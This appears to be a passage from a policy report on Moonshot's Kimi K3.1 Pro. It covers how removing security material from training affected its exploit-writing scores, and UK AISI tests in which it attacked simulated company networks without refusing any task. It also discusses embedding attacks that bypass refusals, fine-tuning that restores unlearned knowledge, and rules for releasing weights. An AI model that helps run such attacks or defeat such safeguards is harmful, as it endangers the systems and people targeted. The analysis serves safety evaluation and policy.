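Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. Each task gave the model the program, its source code and a short hint. To succeed, the model had to make the program run code of the model's choosing within three attempts. The table combines the results from Maier's account with those in Constantin's (2026) *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

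| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it reversed only about a sixth of the 57.2-point gain in score from the later training. The effect on a single attempt may have been somewhat larger. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the two K3.1 Pro scores would correspond to success rates of about 54% and 43% per attempt.

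The effect was probably so limited for two reasons. Moonshot removed material only from the later training, and Kimi K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. Hacking also draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The method may work better for subjects that depend more on specific facts, such as hazardous biology, but this experiment does not test that.

Removal is not permanent either, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model on security material. The comparison Maier describes does not measure how much training this would take. Che and colleagues' results on unlearning are concerning, because a few steps of fine-tuning restored the hazardous knowledge. But their models had learned the material and then lost access to it, so a model that never saw it might take longer to train.

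Independent tests confirm that the released model is still good at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on three simulated company networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that the released model did about as well as a model Anthropic had introduced in June, although neither completed the hardest network. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) puts the cost of each successful attack at about $42.

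K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify it. An attack like CAVGAN's would add nothing for hacking, because there was no refusal to overcome. The earlier Kimi K3 had a similar weakness. It scored 32% on a different test of exploiting software flaws, in an evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency. According to TechInformed, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. The closed American models in that comparison ran with their outside safeguards off, but their public versions have them on. Two models with the same test score can therefore differ greatly in what an ordinary user can do with them.

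### Rules for releasing weights

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company ranks K3.1 Pro behind closed models released at least three months earlier, and says open models help defenders, for example by checking old software that seldom gets a security review.

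The principle had some effect in this case. By Moonshot's own figures, the unfiltered version would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's open model, and the released version was worse. But the limit is relative, so as closed models improve, a company can release ever more dangerous weights and still stay behind them.

Being a few months behind also matters less when the leading model is tightly controlled. Martin notes that Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests, which Moonshot cannot do with weights that people run themselves. The delay still gives defenders some time to prepare. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Its December results suggest that the gap has stayed broadly the same since then.

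In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find software vulnerabilities, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*. It is unclear how the controls would treat a general-purpose model that can also do these things. They would govern what companies may export, which is different from requiring them to test a model before releasing it.

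A useful test before release would examine the model as an attacker could run it, without its refusals or any outside filter. Published embedding attacks help here because they can show within seconds whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability. The developer should also fine-tune a copy on the kind of material it removed and measure how quickly the ability returns. Outside testers need access before the weights are public so that their findings can affect the decision to release. AISI published its results on K3.1 Pro in December, about a month after Moonshot had released the weights and could no longer withdraw them.
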